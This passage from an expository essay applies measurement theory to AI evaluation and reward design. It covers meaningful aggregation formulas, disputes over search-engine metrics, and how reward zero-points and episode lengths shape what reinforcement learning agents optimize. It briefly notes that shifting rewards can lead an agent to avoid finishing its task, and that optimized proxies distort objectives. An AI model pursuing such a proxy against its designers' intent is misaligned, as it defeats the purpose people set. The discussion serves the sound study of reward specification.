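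Changing a scale's zero can matter as much as changing its unit. Suppose one answer scores 3 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, and another scores 4 for both, on conjoint scales with a shared unit and separate zeros. If we judge each answer by its lower score, the second wins by 4 to 3. Adding 10 to both accuracy scores is admissible, and then the first wins by 6 to 4. If we add the scores instead, the first answer wins both times, by 9 to 8 and then by 19 to 18. A designer who judges an answer by its weakest attribute needs to know more about the attributes than one who adds them up.

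### When the inputs share a unit

A formula can fail the test even when its quantities share a ratio scale. *Meaningfulness and the Possible Psychophysical Laws*, a set of lecture slides, discusses a model of perceived risk that Pollatsek and Tversky proposed in 1970. For a gamble with expected payoff E and variance V, the model gives a risk of tV − (1 − t)E. The number t lies between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person, so it looks like a measure of how much variability bothers someone.

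Roskam objected in 1989 that the model's predictions depend on the currency. He took a person with t = 0.7 and an exchange rate of 2.56 guilders to the dollar, and compared two gambles with even odds:

| Gamble | Risk worked out in dollars | Risk worked out in guilders |
|---|---|---|
| Win $1 or lose $0.50 | 0.32 | 2.39 |
| Win nothing or lose $1.25 | 0.46 | 2.27 |

The second gamble is riskier in dollars, but the first is riskier in guilders. The variance is an average of squared amounts, so switching to guilders multiplies it by 2.56², or about 6.55, but multiplies the expected payoff by only 2.56. To get the same ranking in both currencies, we would have to give this person a t of 0.7 in dollars and about 0.48 in guilders, so t depends on the currency as well as the person. One fix is to replace the variance with its square root, the standard deviation, which is in the same unit as the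 payoff. A designer who subtracts a fixed multiple of the variance from an agent's average return has the same problem, since doubling every reward doubles the average and quadruples the variance.

### From scale types to formulas

So far we have started with a formula and tested it. We can also start with the scale types and ask which formulas could pass. Physicists have long done this with units. Suppose the period of a pendulum depends only on the mass of the ball, the length of the string, the strength of gravity and the angle of release. Switching from grams to kilograms changes the number for the mass but not the number for the period, so mass can't affect the period. Similar reasoning about the units of length and time shows that, for a given angle, the period is proportional to the square root of the ratio of length to gravity, so making the string four times as long doubles the period.

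In 1959 Luce extended this approach to other types of scale. His "principle of theory construction" is that an admissible transformation of a formula's inputs must lead to an admissible transformation of its output. We can write the principle as a functional equation, which is an equation whose unknown is a function. In the simplest case there is one input x and one output F(x), both positive and both on ratio scales. Multiplying the input by any positive number k must then multiply the output by some positive number K(k), which may depend on k but not on x:

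F(kx) = K(k)F(x)

We can solve this in a few steps. Setting x = 1 gives K(k) = F(k)/F(1). If we write G(x) for F(x)/F(1), the equation becomes

G(kx) = G(k)G(x)

Now choose the number c for which G(2) = 2ᶜ. Since G(4) = G(2)G(2), G(4) must be 4ᶜ. Since G(√2)G(√2) = G(2), G(√2) must be (√2)ᶜ. In the same way, G(x) = xᶜ whenever x is 2 raised to a whole number or a fraction. Such numbers come as close as we like to any positive number. If F is also continuous, so that its output never jumps, then G(x) = xᶜ for every positive x. Writing α for F(1), we get

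F(x) = αxᶜ

So the formula must be a power law. For example, the area of a square is a power of its side length, with c = 2. The function x + x² is not a power law, because doubling x doesn't always multiply the output by the same factor. Doubling x from 1 to 2 triples the output, from 2 to 6, but doubling it from 2 to 4 more than triples the output, from 6 to 20. Luce's result interested psychologists because Stevens had argued, with a lot of data, that the perceived strength of a stimulus is a power of its physical strength.

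When the input and output are both on interval scales, the formula must be a straight line, αx + β. When the input is on an interval scale and the output is on a ratio scale, the only formula that works gives everything the same value. For example, doubling every temperature reading's distance from 20 is an admissible transformation that leaves 20 unchanged. The output at 20 therefore stays the same, so K is 1 and every other output must stay the same too. Since 21 moves to 22 and 22 moves to 24, the outputs for 21, 22 and 24 must all be equal. Stretching by other amounts gives the same result for every reading above 20, and the argument works from any starting point. No formula can therefore turn an interval-scale utility into a useful ratio-scale value without further information.

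### Meaningful rankings and meaningful values

With several inputs, we have to decide how much we want from the output. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, distinguish two demands on a formula whose inputs share a scale. The stronger is that the output should be on the same scale as the inputs. If φ is any admissible transformation, then

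F(φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ)) = φ(F(x₁, …, xₙ))

The output value is then meaningful in the same way as an input, and we can compare it with the inputs. The weaker requirement lets the output have its own scale. Transforming the inputs by φ must still transform the output by some function ψ, but ψ may differ from φ. If the output's scale is ordinal, ψ can be any strictly increasing function, so we require only that the ranking of outputs never changes.

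On a shared interval scale, an average of scores can itself be read as a score, but a sum cannot. Suppose two judges who share a scale give an answer scores of 6 and 8, and a reference answer has a score of 5. The average, 7, and the sum, 14, are both above 5. If we subtract 10 from every score, the judges' scores become −4 and −2 and the reference becomes −5. The average is now −3, still above the reference, but the sum is −6, below it. Sums still rank answers exactly as averages do when every answer has the same number of scores.

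For ordinal scales, the demands for a meaningful ranking and a meaningful output value often coincide. Marichal and Mesiar consider idempotent formulas, which return the common value when all the inputs are equal, as an average does. If scores can lie anywhere in an interval without endpoints, an idempotent formula with a meaningful ranking also has a meaningful output value.

### Inputs on separate scales

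Now suppose that each of several inputs has its own ratio scale. In 1986 the mathematicians Aczél, Roberts and Rosenbaum studied twelve functional equations of Luce's kind, including the one for this case:

F(r₁x₁, …, rₙxₙ) = R(r₁, …, rₙ)F(x₁, …, xₙ)

Here the r's are any positive numbers and R is positive. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, gives the solution for positive inputs and a positive output on a ratio scale. F must be a positive constant times a product g₁(x₁) × … × gₙ(xₙ), where each g turns multiplication into multiplication, as G did above. If F is continuous, the formula must be a product of powers:

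F(x₁, …, xₙ) = ax₁ᶜ¹x₂ᶜ² … xₙᶜⁿ, with a greater than 0

The exponents can be any real numbers. Symmetry means that it makes no difference who gave which score, so all the exponents must be equal. Idempotency then requires a to be 1 and each exponent to be 1/n, which gives the geometric mean.

*Determining merged relative scores* (1990) shows that requiring only a meaningful ranking gives us very little extra choice. If a continuous formula takes positive inputs to positive outputs, and its ranking stays the same when we change each input's unit separately, it must be a continuous, strictly monotonic function of a product of powers of the inputs. Such a function either preserves or reverses the order given by the product. So if we also require symmetry, and that raising a score never lowers the result, every formula that doesn't tie all the options ranks them as the geometric mean does. Aczél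 and Roberts (1989) similarly found, in *On the possible merging functions*, that the arithmetic mean is the only way to merge several people's judgments under many combinations of scale types and other conditions, and that the geometric mean is the only way under even more.

The geometric mean, however, is more sensitive to low scores than the average is. The lecture slides give an example in which three raters score performance A at 5, 5 and 5, and performance B at 8, 9 and 1. B has the higher average, 6 to 5, but if we double the third rater's scores, A leads by 6.67 to 6.33. The geometric mean ranks A first in both cases, by 5 to 4.16 on the original scores, because B's one low score outweighs its two high ones. Someone who thinks B is the better performance may have good reasons, but would need to show that the raters' points are comparable.

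If each input has its own interval scale, almost no formulas pass. Candeal (2023), in *Functional equations stemming from ‘scientific laws’*, credits Aczél, Roberts and Rosenbaum with showing that the only solutions have the form axᵢ + b, where xᵢ is one of the inputs. The result assumes that the output is also on an interval scale, but not that the formula is continuous. The products that worked for ratio scales fail here because the zero point of each input's scale can change.

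An example shows why only one input can count. Suppose the first judge gives A and B scores of 7 and 4, and the second gives them 2 and 3. In another case, the first judge gives C and D scores of 5 and 1, and the second gives them 10 and 60. An admissible transformation of the first judge's scale turns 7 and 4 into 5 and 1, and one of the second's turns 2 and 3 into 10 and 60. The two disagreements therefore differ only by admissible transformations, so a formula with a meaningful ranking must settle both in favour of the same judge, even though the second judge seems to prefer D to C much more strongly than B to A. The same argument applies to any two disagreements of this kind.

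The formula also cannot treat every disagreement as a tie. If it did, scores of (2, 1) would tie with (0, 3), which would tie with (3, 2). Then (2, 1) would tie with (3, 2), even though both judges prefer (3, 2). The same judge must therefore prevail in every disagreement. Economists meet the same obstacle when they try to add up different people's utilities.

Separate ordinal scales are just as restrictive. Candeal reports that a formula with a meaningful ranking must be a constant or a strictly monotonic function of a single input, again without assuming continuity. He also considers inputs that fall into groups, each with its own shared ordinal scale. For instance, three annotators might rate an answer's accuracy on one scale and its clarity on another. If the formula is idempotent, has a meaningful ranking and never falls when a rating rises, it can use only the accuracy ratings or only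 the clarity ratings, so it can't trade one off against the other even if the annotators agree on what each label means.

### Inputs on a shared scale

Far more formulas pass when positive inputs share a ratio scale and the output must be positive and on the same scale. Marichal's general solution is x₁ times any positive function of the ratios x₂/x₁, …, xₙ/x₁. Any such function works because the ratios do not change with the unit. The arithmetic mean, geometric mean, median, minimum and maximum all have this form.

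The general solution for a shared interval scale is similar. We subtract the average from each input and divide by a measure of their spread, which gives numbers that don't depend on the scale's unit or zero point. We can then apply any function to these numbers, multiply the result by the spread and add the average back. When all the inputs are equal, the output must equal them. One formula of this kind is the average minus twice the standard deviation, which penalizes disagreement between judges. It passes the test for scale type, but raising one judge's score can lower the result. If two judges both give 0, the result is 0. If one of them raises their score to 1, the average and standard deviation both become 0.5, and the result falls to −0.5.

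To narrow the choice, we need conditions that have nothing to do with measurement. One is that the formula should be nondecreasing, so that raising a score never lowers the result. Another is symmetry. A third, called bisymmetry, concerns tables of scores. Suppose three judges each score an answer on three criteria, and all nine scores share a scale:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
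| **Judge 1** | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| **Judge 2** | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **Judge 3** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Median** | 5 | 2 | 2 | |

We can combine each judge's three scores and then combine the results across judges, or combine the scores for each criterion and then combine the results across criteria. A formula is bisymmetric if both routes give the same answer for every table with as many rows and columns as the formula has inputs. The median is not bisymmetric, because the row medians here are 5, 5 and 2, which have a median of 5, while the column medians are 5, 2 and 2, which have a median of 2. With the arithmetic mean, both routes give 3.33, the average of all nine scores.

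Marichal states the result for formulas that accept any real numbers as inputs. A formula is symmetric, nondecreasing, bisymmetric and has its output on the same interval scale as its inputs if and only if it is the arithmetic mean, the minimum or the maximum. Without symmetry, the formula can also be a weighted average, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1, or the minimum or maximum of a chosen subset of the inputs. Bisymmetry rules out the median, which a designer can still use if the result may depend on the order in which scores are combined.

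Comparisons of arithmetic means are not meaningful on a shared ordinal scale. Marichal and Mesiar compare the scores (3, 5) with (1, 8), whose averages are 4 and 4.5. An admissible transformation can leave 1 and 8 unchanged while changing 3 to 4 and 5 to 7. The averages are then 5.5 and 4.5, which reverses the order.

If a formula's output is on the same ordinal scale as its inputs, and scores can be any real numbers, the output must always equal one of the inputs. Suppose a formula gives 4 for inputs of 3 and 5. A strictly increasing transformation can leave 3 and 5 unchanged but move 4 to 4.5. The output should then become 4.5, but the formula still gives 4 because its inputs haven't changed. The same contradiction arises for any output that isn't one of the inputs.

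According to Marichal, a formula is symmetric, nondecreasing and has its output on the same ordinal scale as its inputs if and only if it is an order statistic, meaning it always returns the score at a fixed rank, such as the lowest or second lowest. The result is the same if we replace "nondecreasing" with "continuous". Without symmetry, the formula can be any combination of minimums and maximums, such as the lower of the third score and the higher of the first two. If we only need a meaningful ranking, and keep symmetry and monotonicity, the formula can be any strictly increasing function of an order statistic, or it can give every option the same value.

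Monotonicity excludes the mode, which is the most common score. The mode of 1, 2, 5 and 5 is 5. If we raise the 1 to 2 and one of the 5s to 6, the mode falls to 2.

With an odd number of inputs, the median is the middle order statistic. Marichal and Mesiar show that one more condition distinguishes it from the other order statistics. There must be some way of reversing the scale that restores the original scores when done twice, and reversing the inputs this way must reverse the output. A designer has a reason to accept this condition if they want ratings of how good a response is and ratings of how bad it is to give the same verdict. With an even number of scores, people usually define the median as the average of the middle two. For two scores this is the arithmetic mean, which we have seen fail, so on an ordinal scale we have to choose the lower or the upper of the middle two.

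### Permitted formulas

The table collects these results. Each row gives the only formulas that meet all the conditions listed.

| Scales of the inputs | What the output must do | Other conditions | Permitted formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratio | Be on a ratio scale | Positive inputs and output; continuous | ax₁ᶜ¹ … xₙᶜⁿ, with a greater than 0 |
| Separate ratio | Be on a ratio scale | The same, plus symmetric and idempotent | Geometric mean |
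| Shared ratio | Be on the inputs' scale | Positive inputs and output | x₁ times any positive function of x₂/x₁, …, xₙ/x₁ |
| Separate interval | Be on an interval scale | None | axᵢ + b, for a single input xᵢ |
| Shared interval | Be on the inputs' scale | Symmetric, nondecreasing and bisymmetric | Arithmetic mean, minimum, maximum |
| Separate ordinal | Give a meaningful ranking | None | A constant, or a strictly monotonic function of a single input |
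| Shared ordinal | Be on the inputs' scale | Symmetric, and nondecreasing or continuous | Order statistics, such as the median |

These theorems apply only to formulas without constants that have units of their own. The strength of gravity is one such constant, about 9.8 in metres and seconds but about 32 in feet and seconds. With such constants we can make other formulas pass. In Narens and Luce's example, we could give each judge a weight of 1, and change the weights to 1/10 and 1/2 when we multiply the scores by 10 and 2. The weighted totals are then 5 for a and 4 for b in both scorings, so a stays ahead. But the weights now represent how many of one judge's points are worth one of the other's, and somebody has to find that out by observation, as physicists did with the strength of gravity.

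## What a failed or passed test proves

A failed test shows that a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, and a passed test shows that it doesn't. People have drawn stronger lessons from both results, including rules about which statistics researchers may compute. Measurement theorists are more careful. Narens and Luce concede that nobody has fully justified defining meaningfulness as invariance, and that this definition sometimes gives the wrong answer.

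### Why invariance matters

The main attempt at a justification starts with the objects instead of the numbers. A symmetry of a set of objects replaces each object with one from the same set and preserves all the relations among them. Suppose there are rods of every length, and we replace each rod with one twice as long. Longer rods still get longer replacements, and the replacement for two joined rods is as long as their two replacements joined. Someone who could only compare and join rods could not tell the replacements from the originals. So any property definable only by comparing and joining must hold of a rod exactly when it holds of its replacement. "Longer than 150" is not such a property, because a rod of length 100 lacks it and its replacement, of length 200, has it.

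Luce (1978), in *Dimensionally Invariant Numerical Laws Correspond to Meaningful Qualitative Relations*, treats the two tests as equivalent. A numerical statement keeps its truth value under every admissible transformation exactly when the matching relation among the objects is unchanged by every symmetry. If a formula's ranking fails, nobody could have defined that ranking from the observations behind the scales, so it must depend on something else.

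The equivalence fails when objects are sparse. Suppose every rod's length is a whole-number multiple of the shortest rod's. The only symmetry then maps each rod to itself, so it preserves every relation, even "longer than 5", which depends on the unit. Roberts argues in *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness* that we must also consider mappings that preserve the basic relations but don't reach every object. Doubling is one such mapping. It sends the rod of length 3 to the rod of length 6, so it doesn't preserve "longer than 5", and that relation fails the test again.

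When there are only a few options, conjoint value scores can often be changed in more ways than an interval scale allows and still fit the evidence. A designer who treats them as interval-scale scores may therefore judge a conclusion meaningful when the evidence leaves it open.

Even with plenty of objects, a pass proves less than a failure. *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness* (Suppes, 2006), a review of a book by Narens, discusses theories that build probability from judgments of which events are more likely. In some of these theories, the only symmetry maps every event to itself, so every statement passes. Suppes and Narens agree that passing this way can't make every statement meaningful. We also have to ask whether the relations we started with are enough to define what a statement claims.

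AI designers are in the same position when they use absolute scales. The share of annotators who prefer a response, for example, has no arbitrary unit or zero. We could rank responses by a useless formula, such as the cube of that share plus the number of commas in the response, and the ranking would still pass the test.

### Whether scale type dictates the statistics

Stevens used invariance to set a rule for which statistics researchers may compute. Under this rule, they may compute the mode when numbers are only labels, the median once the numbers have an order, the mean and standard deviation on an interval scale, and the geometric mean only on a ratio scale.

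Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, mocked the rule with a parable about a professor who teaches students never to average test scores, because they are only ordinal, but secretly averages them himself. After retiring, he sells cloth numbers for football shirts from a vending machine. The freshman team buys 1,600 and complains that they are too low. A statistician finds that the numbers originally in the machine had an average of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the freshmen's average is 50.3. The gap of 4 is 10 standard errors (16/√1,600 = 0.4). Whatever the distribution, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. The professor protests that nobody can add football numbers, and the statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The professor then draws more than a billion samples, and only two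 have averages further from 54.3 than the freshmen's.

The forbidden calculation seems to have led to a sensible conclusion. In *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) reply that the conclusion is about how far someone has biased the machine toward low numbers, not about the players, for whom the numbers are only labels. They argue that this bias has an interval scale. If the statistician had only wanted to know whether someone had tampered with the machine, averaging would have been a poor test, because a prankster could remove every number from 1 to 30 and from 70 to 99 without changing the expected average.

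It is a good reply to the parable, but Lord is still partly right. The same cloth numbers are nominal when used to tell players apart and interval when used to detect bias, so nobody can choose the right statistic from the data's scale type without also knowing the question.

*Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) traces the dispute to rival ideas of what measurement is. Suppose we rank ten rocks by which scratches which, number them from 1 to 10, and give any new rock the number of the softest reference rock that is harder than it. On the representational view, comparing average hardness is generally meaningless, because the numbers record only an order. On the operational view, hardness is the number this procedure yields. There are no equally good alternative numberings to test, and anyone with the same ten rocks can check a claim about averages. On the classical view,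 rocks have definite amounts of hardness whether or not anyone knows how to compare them, and the numbers are rough estimates of those amounts.

On the operational view, developers can easily defend any average, because "System A has the higher average on this reward model" is true or false as it stands. But they usually want to conclude that A's answers are better, which goes beyond a report on one measuring procedure.

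Hand also explains how two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two drivers each cover the same 40-kilometre route twice. The first drives at 10 and then 40 kilometres an hour, and the second drives at 20 both times. The first driver has the higher average speed per trip, 25 to 20, but also takes longer on average, 2.5 hours to 2. These results don't contradict each other, because speed and duration are different quantities, and someone who cares about one of them should average that one. The problem arises when a researcher treats both as measures of a third thing, such as driving performance. Speed and duration agree only on the order of individual trips, so only conclusions that follow from that order are safe.

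Part of Stevens's rule still holds. Researchers should make sure that a hypothesis is meaningful for their scale before they test it. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021), a paper on information retrieval (IR), or search, quotes a conclusion to this effect by Marcus-Roberts and Roberts. They conclude that the scale type affects whether a hypothesis is worth testing, but whether a statistical test is appropriate depends only on the population and how the researcher sampled it. For example, a t-test on ordinal ratings can correctly establish that one group's average is higher, but the difference may exist only because of the numbers assigned to the ratings. Hand adds that the restrictions matter much less when someone is only exploring data for ideas.

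### A dispute over search-engine scores

Some of Stevens's critics argued that breaking the rule rarely does harm in practice. Ferrante and colleagues checked this for search engines. One common score, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. They compare two systems on two queries:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Average reciprocal rank | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
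| System A | 1st | 4th | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| System B | 2nd | 2nd | 0.5 | 2 |

A wins on reciprocal rank and B wins on position, just as with the two drivers. Ferrante and colleagues argue that reciprocal rank is not an interval scale because its possible values (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on) are unevenly spaced, and that most other popular search measures have the same defect. They propose listing a measure's possible values in order and replacing each with its place in the list, which makes the steps equal. They reran evaluations on several standard test collections with the original and the re-spaced scores. Re-spacing changed, on average, 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly, with some significant differences disappearing and others emerging.

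They also found a problem, unrelated to spacing, with averaging over queries. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system returned. If every system returns ten documents for a query, both measures rank the systems by how many relevant documents they found, so the rankings agree. After averaging over queries, they can disagree. Suppose one query has 2 relevant documents and another has 20. System A finds 2 and 4 of them, and system B finds 1 and 8. B has the higher average precision, 0.45 to 0.3, but A has the higher average recall, 0.6 to 0.45. Recall has a different unit for each query, since finding one more relevant document adds 1/2 for the first and 1/20 for the second. In one standard collection, the rank correlation between the two measures was 1 on every query, but only 0.86 after averaging.

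Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, objects that a search measure is meant to represent how useful a list of results is to a user, and that the existing measures do this better than the re-spaced ones. On this view, an interval scale only needs the gaps between its values to match the gaps in usefulness, so the values don't have to be evenly spaced. If reciprocal rank matches users' experience, re-spacing it distorts the results, and if it doesn't, re-spacing is unlikely to help.

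In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) answer that the theorems on interval scales do require even spacing. They cite the solvability condition, which requires any larger gap to contain a gap of equal size to any smaller one. They also say that Moffat overlooks the concept of meaningfulness.

Moffat seems right about spacing. The four parcel outcomes discussed earlier had unevenly spaced utilities of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, yet utility has an interval scale because choices among gambles fixed the size of each gap. But Moffat's position needs the same kind of evidence. Reciprocal rank falls by 0.5 when the first relevant result moves from first place to second, and by another 0.5 when it drops from second place off the list. Researchers could ask users whether they are indifferent between a relevant result in second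 place for certain and an even chance of one in first place or no relevant result. Without such evidence, we know only that earlier is better, and neither average in the table shows which system is more useful.

The 25% figure shows how often the decisions depended on the spacing, which is often enough to show that the choice of spacing is not harmless. It does not show that the original decisions were wrong, because equal steps are as much an assumption as the original steps.

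### What a pass leaves open

A formula can pass the test and still measure the wrong thing. Hand discusses measuring hunger by the weight of food an animal eats. Weight has a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one animal ate twice as much as another. But the logarithm of the weight would be just as good an index of hunger, so the weight is at best an ordinal measure of hunger. A developer who measures users' satisfaction by the minutes they spend with a chatbot has the same problem. It is meaningful to say that one user spent twice as many minutes as another, but it doesn't follow that the first user is twice as satisfied, or more satisfied at all.

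Invariance can't show whether a measure is valid, meaning that it captures what it is supposed to capture. One way to check validity is to test whether the measure relates to other variables as theory predicts. Hand warns that even a precise, well-defined proxy can distort people's objectives once an institution uses it for control, and gives school league tables as an example. Training an AI system to increase a number also uses that number for control.

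A formula can also combine the right quantities badly. Suppose a designer scores a self-driving car by multiplying its average speed by its average distance between crashes. Both quantities have ratio scales, so the ranking is meaningful, but a car scores higher if it doubles its speed and crashes almost twice as often per kilometre.

Heilmann (2015), in *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, proposes treating the theory as a library of theorems about when numbers can represent qualitative relations. This modest reading fits the limits above. The theorems help people form concepts, which is one part of measurement. A designer can use them to find out what conditions people's judgments would have to meet for a total to represent those judgments, but must look elsewhere to find out whether the judgments meet them.

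Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, objects that this reading cuts the theory off from the science that prompted it. For Rizza, the theory's purpose is to encode empirical facts in symbols so that we can decode them again. One example is a proposed law for how well rats solve problems, which adds scores for hunger and the size of the food reward, then multiplies the total by a score for prior learning. The theory gives conditions that the ranking of performances must meet for this formula to encode it, so observations of rats could show that the formula is wrong. An AI designer can likewise ask which observations would show that an objective has the wrong form.

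### Options after a failure

Suppose raters label answers useless, poor, good or excellent. Assistant A's answers are all good, while half of assistant B's are poor and half are excellent. The labels are ordinal, so "A has the higher average" fails the test. Hand describes a way to explore such a failure, taken from a clinical trial with four levels of severity, which is to fix the extremes at 0 and 1 and let the middle values vary. If "useless" is worth 0, "poor" u, "good" v and "excellent" 1, A averages v and B averages (1 + u)/2. So A has the higher average exactly when "good" is more than halfway from "poor" to "excellent".

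This shows the developer what stronger evidence to gather. They could ask raters whether moving from poor to good is a bigger improvement than moving from good to excellent, or offer them gambles between the labels. If the answers are consistent, the averages may become meaningful.

The developer could instead **adopt a convention**. If the developer declares the four labels equally spaced, A and B tie exactly, so the slightest departure from equal spacing would decide the winner. For two judges who use separate scales, the convention might be that 0 means no answer and 10 means an expert's answer. Conventions let different people compare results, but this one only hides the arbitrary choice unless the developer has an argument that the gap between no answer and an expert's answer matters equally to both judges.

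**Changing the formula** is easy, but it can change the question being answered. The lower median ranks A above B because it rates A good and B poor, while the upper median ranks B above A because it rates B excellent and A good. Both formulas pass the test, but the lower median suits someone worried about bad answers, and the upper median suits someone hoping for brilliant ones. Hand describes a statistician who warned against analysing the logarithms of calves' weights, because farmers are not paid according to the logarithm of a calf's weight.

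Finally, the developer can **weaken the conclusion**. "A gives fewer poor answers and B gives more excellent ones" is true however we number the labels. Sometimes a weaker conclusion is still enough to choose between A and B. Suppose we sort each one's ratings from worst to best. If every rating of A's is at least as high as B's in the same position, and at least one is higher, then A has the higher average under every numbering that keeps the order. Developers also often know more than the order of the labels. If they are confident that "good" is closer to "excellent" than to "poor", they can rule out the other numberings, and in the original comparison A has the higher average under all that remain.

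## Rewards that are added up over time

An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries to maximize its expected return, so the formula to test for meaningfulness is a sum of rewards. When the rewards share an interval scale, their sums rank options reliably only if every option has the same number of terms, but episodes often have different numbers of steps.

### Episodes of different lengths

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The first ends the episode after one step, with a reward of 10. The second takes five steps, with a reward of 1 for each step.

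| | First route's return | Second route's return | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 10 | 5 | First |
| Every reward doubled | 20 | 10 | First |
| 2 added to every reward | 12 | 15 | Second |

Adding b to every reward adds b to the first return and 5b to the second, so the second route has the higher return whenever b is more than 1.25. "The first route has the higher return" is therefore meaningful if the rewards share a ratio scale, but not if they share only an interval scale. If both routes took five steps, both returns would rise by 5b and their order could not change.

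Discounting doesn't remove the problem. With a discount factor γ below 1, adding b to every reward adds b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an n-step episode, which still depends on n. If no episode ends, every return rises by the same amount, b/(1 − γ).

The zero point can determine whether an agent does best by finishing its task. An agent that gets −1 at every step until it reaches a goal does best by getting there quickly. If we add 2 to each reward, it gets 1 per step and does best by never arriving. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions that language models write, similarly warns that per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't add up with each step, though it can still change which behaviour scores best.

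Learned rewards often have no fixed zero. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, in which a person compares two short segments of behaviour and the learning algorithm assumes that the person tends to prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. The two segments normally have equal lengths, so a constant added to every reward cancels, and the comparisons can't determine it. The learned function still contains some arbitrary constant, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this constant can determine whether ending an episode is desirable. One remedy it gives is to treat each finished episode as continuing forever in its final state with a reward of 0. Another common practice is to make all episodes the same length, so that the constant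 doesn't matter.

### Where the zero comes from

Utility has only an interval scale, so if rewards represent preferences, something else has to supply their zero.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find it in the option of taking no further steps. They consider preferences among gambles whose outcomes are trajectories, which are finite sequences of steps. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms alone give each trajectory a utility, but they don't relate that utility to the trajectory's parts, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom called memorylessness. Suppose a trajectory has brought the agent to some state, and L and M are gambles over what happens next. The axiom requires that the past followed by L be at least as good as the past followed by M exactly when L is at least as good as M on its own, so the agent can compare its options without considering the past.

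Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some utility function represents them in which the empty trajectory, with no steps, has utility 0 and every step t followed by a trajectory τ has utility

u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

Here r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that comes later. The proof relies on the uniqueness of utility, which means that two utility functions that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their unit and zero point. For a given step t, we can measure the value of what follows by u(τ) or by u(t followed by τ). Memorylessness guarantees that both rank all gambles over the future identically, so u(t followed by τ) must equal u(τ) times a positive number, m(t), plus a constant, r(t).

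If nothing follows t, the formula reduces to u(t) = r(t). The reward for a step is therefore the utility of taking it and then stopping, minus the utility of stopping at once. Like a change in temperature, it is a difference between two interval-scale values, so the arbitrary zero cancels and only the unit is arbitrary. This is why the theorem makes r unique up to a positive factor. A reward of 0 means the person is indifferent between stopping before the step and stopping just after it. If two steps have positive rewards and one reward is twice the other, the person is indifferent between taking the step with the smaller reward for certain and an even chance of taking the other step or stopping at once.

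The multiplier m is the factor by which the utility difference between two futures grows or shrinks when t comes first. It is a ratio of two utility differences, so it doesn't depend on the unit or the zero of the utility scale. This makes m unique, except where every possible continuation is as good as stopping, in which case any multiplier gives the same result.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to represent, because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. They are right about the number 7, but a reward carries more information than a utility, since its sign and its ratio to other rewards both reflect preferences.

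The theorem assumes that stopping is equally good everywhere, since it gives every empty trajectory a utility of 0. Someone who prefers the robot to stop at the customer's door rather than in the middle of a road has to express this through the rewards for reaching each place.

### When an ordinary sum is enough

Most reinforcement learning uses a sum without multipliers that vary from step to step. To get such a sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose two gambles each have a branch with the same probability, and both branches begin with the same trajectory. Under additivity, the preference between the gambles must not change if we replace that opening trajectory in both with another that ends in the same state.

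To see why this forces m to be 1, toss a fair coin and compare two gambles:

- heads brings the trajectory τ, and tails brings nothing
- heads brings nothing, and tails brings τ

These two gambles are equally good. If we add the step t to the start of the heads branch in both, the first gamble gives t followed by τ on heads and nothing on tails, and the second gives t on heads and τ on tails. Additivity requires the gambles to remain equally good, so r(t) + m(t)u(τ) must equal r(t) + u(τ). Therefore m(t) must be 1 unless u(τ) is 0.

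The axiom excludes the preferences of someone playing for points in a video game with a double-points bonus. Suppose t is collecting the bonus, which earns nothing itself but doubles all later points, and τ normally earns 3 points. A player who cares about expected points values the first of the new gambles at 3 (half of 6) and the second at 1.5 (half of 3). These preferences are memoryless, because doubling all later points never changes which future is better, but they aren't additive. A sum of per-step rewards can represent them only if the state includes whether the player has the bonus.

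When rewards are additive, joining trajectories in time is like laying rods end to end. The value of two joined trajectories is the sum of their values, and replacing either part with a better one improves the whole. But rewards, unlike lengths, can be negative, and one trajectory can follow another only if it starts where the other ends.

A still stronger axiom suits goals for which only the final state matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to diving and figure skating, where how the athlete performs also matters. Under this axiom, the utility of a trajectory from s to s' is φ(s') − φ(s), where φ gives each state a number. The function φ has an interval scale, so the rewards, which are differences in φ, again have a ratio scale.

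### Two answers to the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach a similar theorem from preferences over histories of observations and actions, which lets the environment have features that the agent can't see. Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, gives each step t a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. For any two futures A and B, the person must be indifferent between these gambles:

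- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

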